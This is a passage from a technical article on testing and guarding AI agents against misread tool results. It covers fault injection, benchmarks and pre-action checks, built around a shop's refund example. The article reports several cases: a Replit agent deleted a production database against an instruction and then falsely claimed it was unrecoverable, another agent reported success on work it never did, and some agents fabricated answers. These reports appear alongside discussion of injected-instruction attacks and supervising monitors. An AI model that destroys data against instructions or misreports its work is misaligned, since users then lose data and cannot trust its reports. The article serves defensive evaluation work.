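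Agents skip such checks in tests too. *ComplexMCP* (2026) reports that even leading models often act without looking at the current state. In its example, a shopping cart already contains a banana, and the agent adds the requested items and checks out without removing it. Better reading wouldn't prevent this error, because the agent never checked the cart and so had no result to read.

The PocketOS deletion was so harmful because no safeguard kept the assumption from causing the loss. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab confirms that the key gave access to the whole account and that the command took effect immediately. The same deletion through Railway's website could have been undone for 48 hours. Railway has since extended the same 48-hour window to commands sent by programs, which protects customers whether an agent has misread something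 or guessed. Other safeguards, such as requiring confirmation, act before the deletion.

The two accounts disagree about how bad the loss was, mainly because they were written at different times. Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when the company was working from a three-month-old backup. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* repeats Crane's report that some rental firms couldn't find records for customers who had come to collect their cars. Abdelwahab, writing later, reports that Railway recovered all the data.

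An agent can also make a loss worse by misjudging whether it can be reversed. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a case from July 2025 in which a Replit agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database after he had told it not to change anything. The agent then told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored. He tried anyway and recovered it. The deletion wasn't clearly a reading error, since it violated an instruction, but a user who believed the agent's claim would have given up data that could still be recovered.

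## How can reading errors be found before deployment?

A shop can test its refund agent on saved order lists before the agent handles real money. The shop controls what the tools return, so it can work out the right refund in advance and add errors on purpose. But the programs that score such tests also make mistakes. One common scoring method ranked models in an order almost unrelated to how well they had done their tasks.

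### Recording and replaying tool results

A test suite for the refund agent could work like this:

1. The shop runs the agent on typical requests, and the harness saves every tool call and its result. The Berg list is one such recording.
2. A person or a short program works out the right action from the shop's records, which for Anna is $45.99 on order 1042 and $30.00 on order 1044. Taking the answer from another model could build that model's reading errors into the test.
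3. The agent receives the same request again, and the harness answers its calls from the recording. A dummy refund tool logs the payments without making them. This is the clean run.
4. The shop repeats the run with one change to one result. For example, it replaces the amount of order 1042 with `[REDACTED]`. The agent should now refund only order 1044 and report that an amount is missing.
5. The shop compares the two runs. If the agent acts correctly in the clean run and wrongly in the other, the fault is the likely cause. Agents vary from run to run, so the shop should repeat both several times.
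6. After changing the prompt or the harness, the shop tests the agent again with the same fault.

The fault also has to reach the agent. Kaynar and colleagues planned a fault in 2,100 runs, but in 118 of them the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a program to compare each faulty run with a clean run on the same input and check whether the fault had left the expected trace. When it hadn't, they repaired the injection and kept the case, because dropping such cases could have biased the set towards easy ones.

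Comparing runs with and without randomly injected faults overstates the harm the faults do, because struggling agents make more calls and so receive more faults. In the arithmetic test by Adeniji and colleagues, every calculator call had the same chance of returning a wrong result. The model Nemotron 3 Ultra's accuracy was about 26 points lower in runs with a fault than in runs without one. The difference was 8.4 points when the researchers compared runs by whether the first call had a fault, which depends only on chance.

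### AgentCheck

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes an open-source program, released in July 2026, that automates much of this for agents whose tools use the Model Context Protocol. The program first runs the agent with its real tools and stores each response under the tool's name, the arguments and the call number. In the next run, it answers matching calls with the stored responses but changes exactly one of them. The developer can then add a fix and run the agent against the same fault, and the program reports whether the failed checks now pass.

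A fault can lead the agent to make calls that aren't in the store. AgentCheck sends these calls to the real tools, so the shop should connect it to a test copy of the refund tool. Mazumder and Lia recommend using AgentCheck only with read-only or isolated servers, since the clean run makes real calls too.

The program comes with 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. Four of the faults are tool failures, such as a timeout or a renamed field. Another four are bad data without an error message: an outdated value, two tools that contradict each other, an answer to a different question, and an empty result. The rest are security attacks, such as instructions hidden in a result. To pass a scenario with bad data, the agent has to point out the problem.

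Mazumder and Lia tested four models, one of them in two harnesses:

| Model | Tool failures (of 40) | Bad data (of 40) | Attacks (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, either harness | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Every model did worst with bad data. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population, and the tool returned 1.21 billion from the 2011 census instead of about 1.43 billion. The result included the year. Gemini (in both harnesses) and Llama presented the old figure as current, while DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 mini gave a 2024 figure. The old figure was a source error, but the models that overlooked the year also misread the result.

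The researchers then tried several fixes on Llama, the weakest model. Automatically repeating failed calls raised its passes from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10 each for timeouts and permission denials. With outdated values, the model passed 3 or 4 of the 10 scenarios whatever the fix.

The test's design probably explains part of the success with permission denials. AgentCheck changes only one numbered call, so a repeated call gets a normal response, whereas a real denial would usually persist. Mazumder and Lia caution that a confirmed fix applies to one fault in one scenario and does not show general reliability. They also tested only one fault at a time.

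### Faults and rewording together

In daily use, several services may have problems at once, and customers rarely phrase a request the way a test does. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines these difficulties in 20 simulated tasks from scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. It measures *R*(*k*, ε, λ), the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed, where ε sets how much the wording changes and λ sets how often tools fail. A fixed rule checks whether each run left the simulated system in the right state.

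Gupta ran each task twice per setting (*k* = 2). The reworded tasks included synonyms, irrelevant details and customers who corrected themselves halfway through. At the higher fault level, about 17.5% of tool calls had a fault, which could be a timeout, a rate limit, a partial response, a renamed field or outdated data.

Rewording the requests lowered the success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 96.9% to 88.1%. When the tests also included faults, it succeeded in both runs 84.0% of the time. GPT-4o did about equally well at 82 times the cost, though both models are now old.

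Gupta also tested single faults and concluded that rate limits, where a service refuses further calls for a while, do the most harm, but this conclusion rests on very few failures. Of the 80 runs in each condition, 5 failed with rate limits, 3 with a mixture of faults, 2 with partial responses and 1 with timeouts. Partial responses look much less dangerous here than in the study by Kaynar and colleagues, where agents fabricated in 38.3% of such runs. But most calls in Gupta's test had no fault, and Gupta did not score what the agent told the user.

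### Tests that need no known answer

Working out the right action for thousands of order lists takes time. Software testers often avoid this work with metamorphic testing, in which they change an input in a way that should have a predictable effect, then compare the two outputs. *LLMORPH* (2026), a testing program for language models, uses rules such as "adding random spaces to the question should not change the answer". *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) applies the same idea to systems that process documents, whose output shouldn't change substantially when only the file format changes.

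The shop could test its agent with changes like these:

| Change to the order list | Expected effect on the refunds | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the orders | None | Relying on an order's position |
| Add an unpaid order from Bernd Berg | None | Using another customer's record |
| Rename `amount_cents` to `price_in_cents` | None | Relying on a familiar field name |
| Raise the amount of order 1042 by 1,000 cents | The refund rises by $10.00 | Misread unit or invented amount |
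| Add a refund date to order 1042 | No refund for order 1042 | Ignored date |

In these tests, the shop compares what the agent pays when given the original list with what it pays when given the changed one, so nobody has to know that the right total is $75.99.

The last two rows are essential, because an agent that never issues refunds would pass the other three. So would an agent that mistakes cents for dollars, since it would pay $4,599.00 every time. But when the amount rises by 1,000 cents, that agent raises the refund by $1,000.00 instead of $10.00, which exposes the error. An agent that ignores the second page would pass all five tests, because none of them changes that page. The shop should therefore change each value that ought to matter, including the amount of order 1044.

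A test change that should not affect the agent's answer must preserve the information needed to answer. Renaming `amount_cents` to `amount`, for example, would remove the unit. When a field is renamed, any mention of it in the tool's description must be updated too. Shuffling a list is unsuitable when its order carries information, as when a customer asks about her latest purchase and the records have no dates.

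An agent can make different payments on two runs with the same list, so a difference between the original and the shuffled list doesn't prove that shuffling caused it. The shop needs to run the original list several times to see how much the payments vary without shuffling.

Raising an amount in such a test produces another valid list, which the agent should follow. This differs from injecting an error, where the agent should notice that the amount is wrong.

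Related tests on agents often change something other than the tool results. Gupta reworded the tasks. *AgentAssay* (2026) removes tools, lists them in a different order or replaces the model. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) is closer to the third row of the table because one of its five ways of altering tool results is to change the field names. AgentCheck has ten scenarios that rename or remove fields, and every model passed all of them, but they test whether agents deal openly with the mismatch, not whether they take the same action as before. For shuffled records, the closest evidence is Kate and colleagues' finding that a record's position affects accuracy, but their models answered questions and took no actions.

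### How many runs are enough?

Suppose that the agent handles *n* test requests without a wrong refund. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The approximation is good for more than about 30 runs:

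| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that passes all 300 test runs could still have a failure rate as high as about 1.0%, which would mean about 10 wrong refunds a day at a shop that issues 1,000. If it fails one of the 300 runs, that upper limit rises to about 1.6%. Gupta estimates that measuring rare failures precisely may take more than 10,000 runs. That could be affordable for short tasks, since all 1,280 runs in *ReliabilityBench* cost less than $10. Newer models and longer order lists would cost more.

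Some studies report a wider range than the table's formula gives for the same result. Adeniji and colleagues, for example, found that an automatic label matched a human reviewer's in 19 out of 19 cases, with a 95% interval of 82.4% to 100%. The upper limit on the error rate is therefore 17.6%, compared with about 15% from the formula. The limits differ because their interval splits the 5% chance of error equally between its two ends, while the formula puts all of it at one end.

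Ten scenarios per fault are enough to find large weaknesses but not to rank models. Passing 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true pass rate from 35% to 93%. In AgentCheck's main comparison, Llama passed 1 of the 10 scenarios in which the tool answered a different question. In the experiment with fixes, it passed 3 of the same 10 before any fix was in place, so an improvement from 1 to 3 could be chance.

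The formula is also valid only if the test runs resemble real requests. If the shop runs the Berg list 300 times without a failure, it has learned a lot about that list but very little about how the agent would handle a customer with 40 orders. The shop would get a much better estimate of the overall failure rate from 300 different requests drawn at random from real traffic than from 30 requests run ten times each. Repeating requests is still useful for finding the ones the agent handles inconsistently.

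### Text matching and a stricter validator

Gurram showed how much a result can depend on the scoring. The benchmark's reference texts only described the tasks, and a simple program accepted any answer that contained the beginning of the reference text or one of its first few longer words.

Gurram replaced this with a validator that uses fixed rules and checks four things, here applied to Anna's refund:

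- **Tools:** The agent made every necessary call, in a permitted order.
- **Parameters:** The calls that actually ran had the right values. A refund on order 1041 would fail.
- **State:** The agent made all the right changes and no others. A second refund on order 1042 would fail.
- **Answer:** The message to Anna contains every required value, and the correct tool results support every amount, date or name in it.

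A run must pass all four checks, except that tasks involving no changes skip the state check. The tools were simulated and gave repeatable results, so the validator could recompute what they should have returned. To test this, Gurram replayed 10,396 logged results, and all matched except for the dates in weather forecasts.

The table gives the share of runs that each method accepted. The last column is a majority vote of three language models that compared the answers with the reference texts:

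| Model | Validator | Text matching | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.1% | 54.3% | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 71.2% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.3% | 74.2% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 56.5% | 60.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47.1% | 68.3% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.7% | 52.6% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.6% | 63.4% | 29.4% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 94% of these tasks, but it still ranked above o3-mini under text matching, while o3-mini ranked first under the validator. The text-matching and validator rankings were almost unrelated (Kendall's τ = 0.14, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The o3-mini figures come from only 35 tasks, compared with 306 for each of the other models.

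The validator needs a correct answer key, but the tool calls in the benchmark's own key contradicted the request in 360 of 945 tasks. In many of these tasks, the program that wrote them had chosen one set of random values for the request and another for the key. Gurram therefore derived the correct calls from the requests. With the original key, the average score would have been 27.5% instead of 46.8%.

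### Language models and people as judges

Researchers usually measure the agreement between two judges with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would be expected to agree if each judge assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

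Gurram compared the verdicts of language-model judges with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 100 runs. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 across 17 combinations of judge and prompt. Changing only the prompt could move a single judge's kappa by 0.23 to 0.39. The judges also missed most of the damage from a wrong argument in a paired experiment.

The human annotators weren't a reliable standard either. They agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.88), but they saw the same uninformative reference texts as the model judges. The validator agreed only moderately with their majority (κ = 0.53). Gurram checked the 18 disagreements against the correct tool results and judged the validator right in 16 and the annotators right in none, with two unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running a tool. Only one person did this check. Gurram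 had also developed the validator's rules while looking at some of the same data, so the validator could be less accurate on new tasks.

AI judges agree much more often when they have the right answer and a simple question. Kaynar and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort 216 runs into categories of behaviour, such as repeating a failed call or drifting from the task. The two models agreed on 67% of runs (κ = 0.58). When they compared the final answers with the correct ones and chose between correct, fabricated and honest failure, they agreed on 94% (κ = 0.91). Having only three categories probably made agreement easier. Both models come from Anthropic and could share the same mistakes, so their agreement alone doesn't prove that they were right.

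The AgentCheck results contain a similar conflict. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed 12.5% of the scenarios under AgentCheck's fixed rules, but a language model that also judged the runs found that DeepSeek had treated faulty or malicious data as correct in 55% of them. Mazumder and Lia rely on the rules and regard the judge's figure as an upper limit. However, the judge had agreed well with two human annotators on how agents responded to faults (κ = 0.87 and 0.75), so the true rate could be well above 12.5%.

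Language models are also poor at finding the cause of a failure in a log. Zhang, Li and colleagues gave five models records of 250 runs, each with one of ten faults. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, named the right fault in 24.8% of cases, while random guessing would get about 9%. For corrupted tool outputs, the right answer was among its top three guesses in only 4 of 25 cases. Giving the models a clean run for comparison helped with some faults, such as slow tools, but made them 5 to 15 percentage points worse at recognizing corrupted outputs. A shop that injects a fault itself knows which value it changed, so an ordinary program can check whether that value reached the refund.

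### Comparing records before and after

A test can also check only what the agent changed and ignore how it did so. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) copies the database before and after each run and lists every record the agent added, deleted or modified. The task's rules describe the expected changes, and the agent fails if it makes any others, except to fields the rules exclude, such as the time of the last update.

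For Anna's request, the only new entries should be refunds of $45.99 on order 1042 and $30.00 on order 1044. An agent that also refunds Anne's order fails, but it would pass a test that checked only for Anna's two refunds. Comparing records is also fairer than requiring a fixed sequence of calls, because an agent may look up the orders in a different way and still refund the right amounts.

Researchers tested nine models on 224 tasks in copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. When the models had no documentation for the services, their pass rates ranged from 29% for Llama 4 Scout to 76% for DeepSeek-V3.2. In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to collect files in a shared hub. It used the wrong part of the service, received empty responses and reported success, even though the hub didn't exist. A judge reading only its final message might have believed it.

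This method doesn't check what the agent tells Anna, so the shop also needs something like the answer check in Gurram's validator. The test should include requests that require no payment, but not only those, because an agent that does nothing would pass them.

### Defects in the tests themselves

Comparing records works only if the simulated tools do what they report. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 34 tools from four benchmarks with the tools' descriptions and confirmed seven defects in the tools and one in the scoring.

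The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated medical records. When an agent tries to change a record, the benchmark reports success but changes nothing, and the scoring program accepts that message as evidence that the request succeeded. The MedAgentBench paper explains this simplification, but the agent isn't told. The success rates for these tasks, from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models, therefore measure whether agents sent the right request. That is useful, but an agent that rereads the record to check its work would find the change missing and might conclude that it had made a mistake.

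In τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, a tool adds mobile data to a phone line. Its description requires the line to be active, but a programmer had disabled the check. Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed 1,120 runs in which the agent added data to a suspended line. The benchmark passed all of them before the researchers repaired the tool and failed all of them afterward. None of the benchmark's reference solutions uses the tool this way, so the defect may have had little effect on published scores.

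In AgentDojo, at least 5 of the 25 tools that change something don't fully match their descriptions. One tool cancels calendar events, which should then disappear according to its description, but they stay in the list. An agent that sees a cancelled event there might reasonably cancel it again, and a tester could mistake this for a reading error. A shop can look for such defects by calling each test tool directly and comparing the records before and after. It can also change one argument at a time, such as the refund amount, and check that the stored record changes to match.

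Labels for an agent's behaviour also need checking. Adeniji and colleagues tested a detector for whether an agent had verified a calculator's result. It agreed poorly with a human reviewer (κ = 0.29). In 12 of the 14 disagreements, it gave the agent too much credit, because it counted any repeated call as verification, even when the agent was stuck in a loop. Two more annotators, who did not see the labels, agreed with each other no better. "Verified" may be too vague to score, and a shop would learn more from checking whether a wrong amount reached the refund tool.

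Technical failures can distort test results even when the scoring is right. In the chemistry task used by Adeniji and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b appeared to answer only 52% of the fault-free questions correctly, but in many runs the server had failed to recognize the model's tool calls and returned them as plain text. The model got 97% right in the runs that the server handled properly. That figure is a better measure of the model, but it may be too high. The server tended to fail when the model requested several lookups at once, so leaving out those runs probably removed some of the harder questions.

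## Which checks can stop an error before the action?

Before the agent issues a refund to a real customer, the harness can check the tool result against rules for that kind of data, the agent's answer against the results it received, and the proposed refund against the order it names. It can't compare the refund with one worked out in advance, as a test before deployment can, because no such answer exists for a real customer's request.

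### When the result arrives

The harness can stop some errors before the model sees the result. *Tools* (2026), the Model Context Protocol's current specification for tool calls, lets a tool publish an output schema. If a tool has one, its server must return structured results that conform to it, and the client, the part of the harness that receives the results, should check that they do. A shop whose order tool has no schema would have to write its own.

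This check would catch `[REDACTED]` in place of order 1042's amount, because `amount_cents` must be a whole number. The harness could then present the result to the agent as an error instead of a success. Sethi and colleagues propose this kind of conversion but leave it to future work. Their results suggest it could help a lot, since Gemini 2.5 Flash was honest about failures the tool itself reported.

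A schema can check what a value means only if its author has written that meaning as a rule. In the specification's weather example, the description of the temperature field gives the unit as Celsius, but the schema requires only that the value be a number. A Fahrenheit reading of 72 would therefore pass.

Limits on values help a little. If the shop sells nothing for more than $2,000, its schema can restrict `amount_cents` to between 1 and 200,000. That would stop a negative amount or one a thousand times too large, but not a 6599 that should be 4599.

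Outdated data, such as yesterday's copy of the database, also passes a schema check. The Model Context Protocol now requires servers to state how long some results stay fresh. This covers resources that the client reads directly, and lists of tools and similar items, but not the data that a tool call returns. The shop could add a field such as `as_of` that gives the time of the copy. Before a refund, the harness could then reject any data more than a few minutes old. Fetching the same copy again would return the same old data, so the second lookup should go to the live database.

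### Rules learned from earlier results

Writing rules for every field takes time. The program in *Outcome Monitors*, from August 2026, learns them from recordings of fault-free runs. It accepts a rule only if the rule held in every recording. The examples in this table are invented to fit the shop:

| Kind of rule | Result that would break it |
|---|---|
| A value in the request reappears in the result | The agent asks for order 1042 and receives order 1043 |
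| A number is always positive | The amount is −4599 |
| A category has only a few possible values | The status is "page not found" |
| Two numbers have a fixed relationship | `amount_cents` is 6599, but `amount_dollars` is 45.99 |
| One date is never earlier than another | The refund date is before the order date |

On difficult tasks from the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, the rules flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of correct results. An earlier version that checked only the schema flagged 55% of the faults and 18% of the correct results.

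When a result breaks a rule, the program leaves the result unchanged and adds a note that names the broken rule and lists tools that could supply the data. The agent can ignore the note. In tests of four DeepSeek and Qwen models on 80 faulty workflows each, the notes raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%.

The list of tools seems to be the useful part. In a separate experiment, notes without the list had no measurable effect, and restoring it raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. Similarly, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that agents in e-commerce workflows that noticed a wrong value did much better if they called the original tool again. A warning about Anna's order should therefore tell the agent where else to look, such as the payment record.

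The rules are much weaker against faults they weren't designed for. Detection fell to about 46% on faults modelled on the production incidents Wu described, mainly because the program missed most errors inside plausible text. The notes also made no difference to task completion on these faults, though agents finished about two thirds of the tasks even without them.

### Making the agent declare a failure

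The harness can also make the agent state whether it received usable data. Telling agents to be careful has had mixed results, but Sethi and colleagues had much more success requiring the agent to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. The prompt listed what counted as a failure, including errors, empty results, redacted values and unreadable text.

With the required status line, Gemini 2.5 Flash's dishonest rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. The response changed from dishonest to acceptable on 92 of the 688 questions, and from acceptable to dishonest on one. Telling the model to check the result, without requiring a status line, lowered the rate only to 6.54%.

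The line also worked when added to the prompts of existing frameworks, though less well. The dishonest rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI's prompt, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents's.

An ordinary program can read the status line, so the harness can act on it. More than 99% of responses marked FAILED were honest reports. Nearly half of the responses without a status line were fabrications, so a harness could hold back any answer that lacks one.

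This test's main limit is that every tool result was unusable. An agent that always wrote FAILED and reported a failed lookup would have scored perfectly, so the test can't measure how often the requirement would make an agent reject good data. The tools were also simulated, and most of the experiments used a single model.

The line also works only if the agent recognizes the failure. If Anna's agent receives only the first page of her orders, it has a usable amount for order 1042 and may well write OK.

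### Checking the answer against the results

A grounding check tests whether the values in an answer appear in the tool results or can be computed from them. Kaynar and colleagues built one into a monitor that supervises the agent. The monitor checks the final answer in up to four stages:

1. **Grounding:** A program picks out the main values in the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool result. One match is enough to pass.
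2. **Restating:** If the answer contains no value that the program can check, the agent has to state its result again.
3. **Recomputation:** If the task asks for a sum, average or count, the program calculates it from the rows the agent received and rejects an answer that differs. This happens before the grounding stage can reject anything, because a correct total may not appear in any single result.
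4. **Drift:** A language model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

The first three stages are ordinary code. A rejection comes with advice, and the agent may revise its answer once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also reviews each step after the first visible error and can give the agent further instructions.

The four agents had these results in runs with a fault:

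| Outcome | No monitor | Without the drift stage | All four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

Checking values in code was an important change from an early version, in which a language model judged whether each answer was made up. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

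The benefit differed between agents. Llama 3.1 8B's share of correct answers rose from 19% to 39%, and DeepSeek-V4's from 68% to 74%. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its share of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points, so its honest failures rose by 12.6 points. The supervising model was stronger than any of the agents, so some of the weaker agents' gains may have come from its advice rather than the checks.

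The monitor helped least when a tool returned only part of the data. The fabrication rate was 38.3% with no monitor, 32.1% with all four stages, and 40.7% when the drift stage was removed. The monitor engages only after an error, and partial data causes no visible error, so the monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs.

Running the checks every time wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose that Anna's agent has read only the first page and plans to tell her that the shop owes her $45.99 in all:

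- The grounding check finds 4599 cents in the record of order 1042.
- The recomputation adds up Anna's unpaid orders in the rows received and also gets 4599 cents.
- The drift check finds that the answer addresses her question.

The answer passes all three checks because they rely on the same incomplete list as the agent.

### A completeness check for Anna's orders

To discover that order 1044 is missing, the harness needs information about rows that it hasn't received. The Berg list provides some, since `next_page` contains "p2". Suppose that the tool also returns a field called `total_matches` with the value 4. The harness can then treat the list as complete only if both of these conditions hold:

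- The last page has no `next_page` value.
- The number of different order numbers received equals `total_matches`.

For Anna, the check would work as follows:

1. The first page contains orders 1041, 1042 and 1043 and a marker for page p2. The harness records that it has three of four orders.
2. The agent proposes a refund of $45.99 and a message closing the case. The harness holds both back and tells the agent that page p2 is unread.
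3. The agent fetches the page, which contains order 1044 for 3000 cents and no further marker. The harness now has four of four orders.
4. The recomputation gives 4599 + 3000 = 7599 cents. The harness accepts refunds of $45.99 and $30.00 and rejects a message giving any total other than $75.99.

The harness should count different order numbers and not rows, because an unstable sort order can return order 1043 twice and hide order 1044.

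Putting `total_matches` at the start of the result also helps, because truncating the result at a fixed length would then leave the count intact. The count can cause a false alarm if someone places an order between the two requests, so after a mismatch the harness should first fetch the whole list again.

A shop can't rely on the protocol to provide these fields. The Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* (2026) covers lists of tools, resources and prompts, but not the records inside a tool's result. A programmer could also misread the standard `resultType` field. Ordinary results have the value "complete", which means that the server needs no further input to finish the request. In the specification's example, a result marked "complete" also contains a pointer to the next page.

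If a tool provides neither a total nor a marker, the number of rows can be a clue that results are missing. The agents in *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) use search tools that return at most five results, a limit stated in the tools' descriptions. An agent that gets five calendar events back may assume there are no others. A harness programmed with the limit can require a narrower search whenever a search returns five results. If there were only five events, the agent runs one unnecessary search.

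Even recent models make mistakes when a tool leaves out the total. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, describes a research assistant for a historical archive. Its search tool returned no more than 20 documents and began with "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 documents matched for the year 1920. Jeffries gave Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same results with incomplete and with full descriptions, and measured how often their answers made a false or unsupported claim:

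| Missing information | Incomplete description | Full description |
|---|---|---|
| The search covered only part of a document | 100% | 8% |
| More documents matched than the tool returned | 62% | 0% |
| The page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| The number identified a document, not a scan | 100% | 94% |

Some of the full descriptions also told the agents how to treat the new information, so the information alone may not explain the whole improvement. Still, a line such as "Showing 3 of 4 orders" is so easy to add that the shop should include it anyway.

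In the last row, agents kept using a document's number as a scan number even when the output labeled it as a document number. Almost every document number was also a valid scan number for something unrelated, so the mistake raised no error. A label may not be enough to prevent this, so if customer numbers and order numbers overlap, the refund tool should reject the wrong kind.

A second model that checks the agent's answer has the same problem as the grounding check. Jeffries gave three models false answers involving the first three kinds of missing information and asked whether the tool output supported the answers. The models accepted them in all 90 judgements when the descriptions were incomplete, and rejected them in all 90 when the descriptions were full.

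The wording of the question affects which errors a checker catches, as does the evidence it receives. In a further test with 46 false answers, the models accepted almost all of them when they were given only the tool output. When they were also given the missing facts, they still accepted 61% if asked whether the answer was supported, but none if asked whether it was correct. A shop that uses a model as a checker should therefore give it the total number of orders and ask whether the refund is correct.

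Harnesses that shorten tool results need to check them afterward. Parsing the shortened text again would have exposed the broken JSON that Sehgal and colleagues found in their own harness. They also replayed 864 recorded results through a new method that cuts only between records, and it broke none of them.

In one recording from a real system, the original harness cut out all 128 records of the kind that pointed to the fault. The agent named the right service in none of five runs with the original harness and in three of six with the repaired one. These runs are too few to show how much the repair improves accuracy.

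### Did the agent read the right record?

Another kind of check is based on which tools the agent used, regardless of the values. *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, the August 2026 study of datasheet extraction, tests two such rules on extractions with the correct value. One flags an agent that never navigated the datasheet. The other flags an agent that navigated it but never used the full-text search or the table extractor, which it would need for a second look.

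The rules found all 50 faults that the researchers planted. The researchers had created these faults by withholding exactly the tools that the rules check for, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would find other failures.

The detector also flagged none of 207 sound extractions. If these were independent, the false-alarm rate would probably be below 1.4%, by the formula for runs without a failure. But many were repeats of the same extraction by the same model. Counting each combination of model and extraction once leaves 74 cases and raises the limit to 4.0%.

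The study also tested a fault that the rules can't detect. In 100 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, the tools returned either nothing or text from the wrong datasheet. The agents answered in only eight runs, and all eight answers were wrong. Six of them accurately reported the contents of the wrong datasheet. Similarly, an agent that opens Anne's order and reads it carefully would satisfy any rule that checks only whether it opened an order.

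### Reading the order again before a refund

To catch that error, the harness can read the order again from the live database before it runs the refund tool, and check three things:

- The order belongs to the customer who is logged in. The harness takes the customer number from the login and not from the agent.
- The shop hasn't refunded the order yet.
- The refund equals `amount_cents` divided by 100.

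The next table shows how these checks would handle errors from the refund example. In every row except the fourth, the agent has read both pages:

| Error | Search for the value in the results | Read the order again | Completeness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,599.00 for order 1042 | Passes if the search ignores units | Stops it: wrong amount | Passes |
| $129.00 for Anne's order 1043 | Passes | Stops it: wrong customer | Passes |
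| An invented refund date and no refund | Stops it if the search covers dates | Doesn't run | Passes |
| Only $45.99, with page two unread | Passes | Passes | Stops it |
| $65.99 because of a database bug | Passes | Passes | Passes |

To catch the last error, the harness would need to compare the amount with the payment record. The third error is easy to miss because the agent issues no refund, so the checks before a payment never run. The harness should also check messages that tell a customer no money is due.

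Gurram tried a related check that compares a call's arguments with the user's request. It separated altered calls from normal ones, but partly because of how the experiment altered them, so Gurram treats it only as a direction for further work. In the refund example, such a check would need information beyond Anna's message, because she never mentions an order number.

How a call identifies its target also affects whether an error is visible. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested 640 edits to 224 program files. When the text had shifted by one line, edits that located it by line number damaged 99.1% of the files without causing an error. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced failed visibly when the text didn't match. A refund call that names "the second order in the list" has the same weakness as an edit by line number. It is safer to require the order number, customer and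 amount together and reject the call if they don't match.

Althoubi also tested a program that checks shell commands before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands but rejected 10.0% of valid ones. Checking the syntax and whether the program exists caught half of the errors. All the false alarms came from checking the commands' options against incomplete help texts. Checks like these wouldn't stop a refund for the wrong order, because the command is valid.

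Some rules require judgement, such as those that depend on whether a customer's reason for a late return is acceptable. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate called JevAct, which checks selected actions before they run. It uses code to check facts in the tool data and a decision model to answer questions about the conversation. In tests with eleven agents, the gains were most consistent on simulated telecom support and a benchmark of tool calls, while results for airline support were mixed.

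A gate also needs a limit on how often it can reject the same agent, or the agent could keep retrying and being rejected endlessly. In *VReAct* (2026), each check may reject only a fixed number of attempts. After that, the agent stops and reports which check failed. A clerk who takes over Anna's case would then know, for example, that the second page of orders never loaded.

If the refund tool times out, the harness should also look for the refund in the payment system before trying again. The payment may have gone through anyway, like the command in Joshi's harness that finished after the reported timeout. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses such read-only checks and allows them to return true, false or unknown. "Unknown" is necessary because a payment may take a few minutes to appear. If the harness treated "not visible yet" as "not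 paid", it could pay Anna twice.

### Previews and confirmation

The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It also recommends that applications ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and show the user the tool's inputs.

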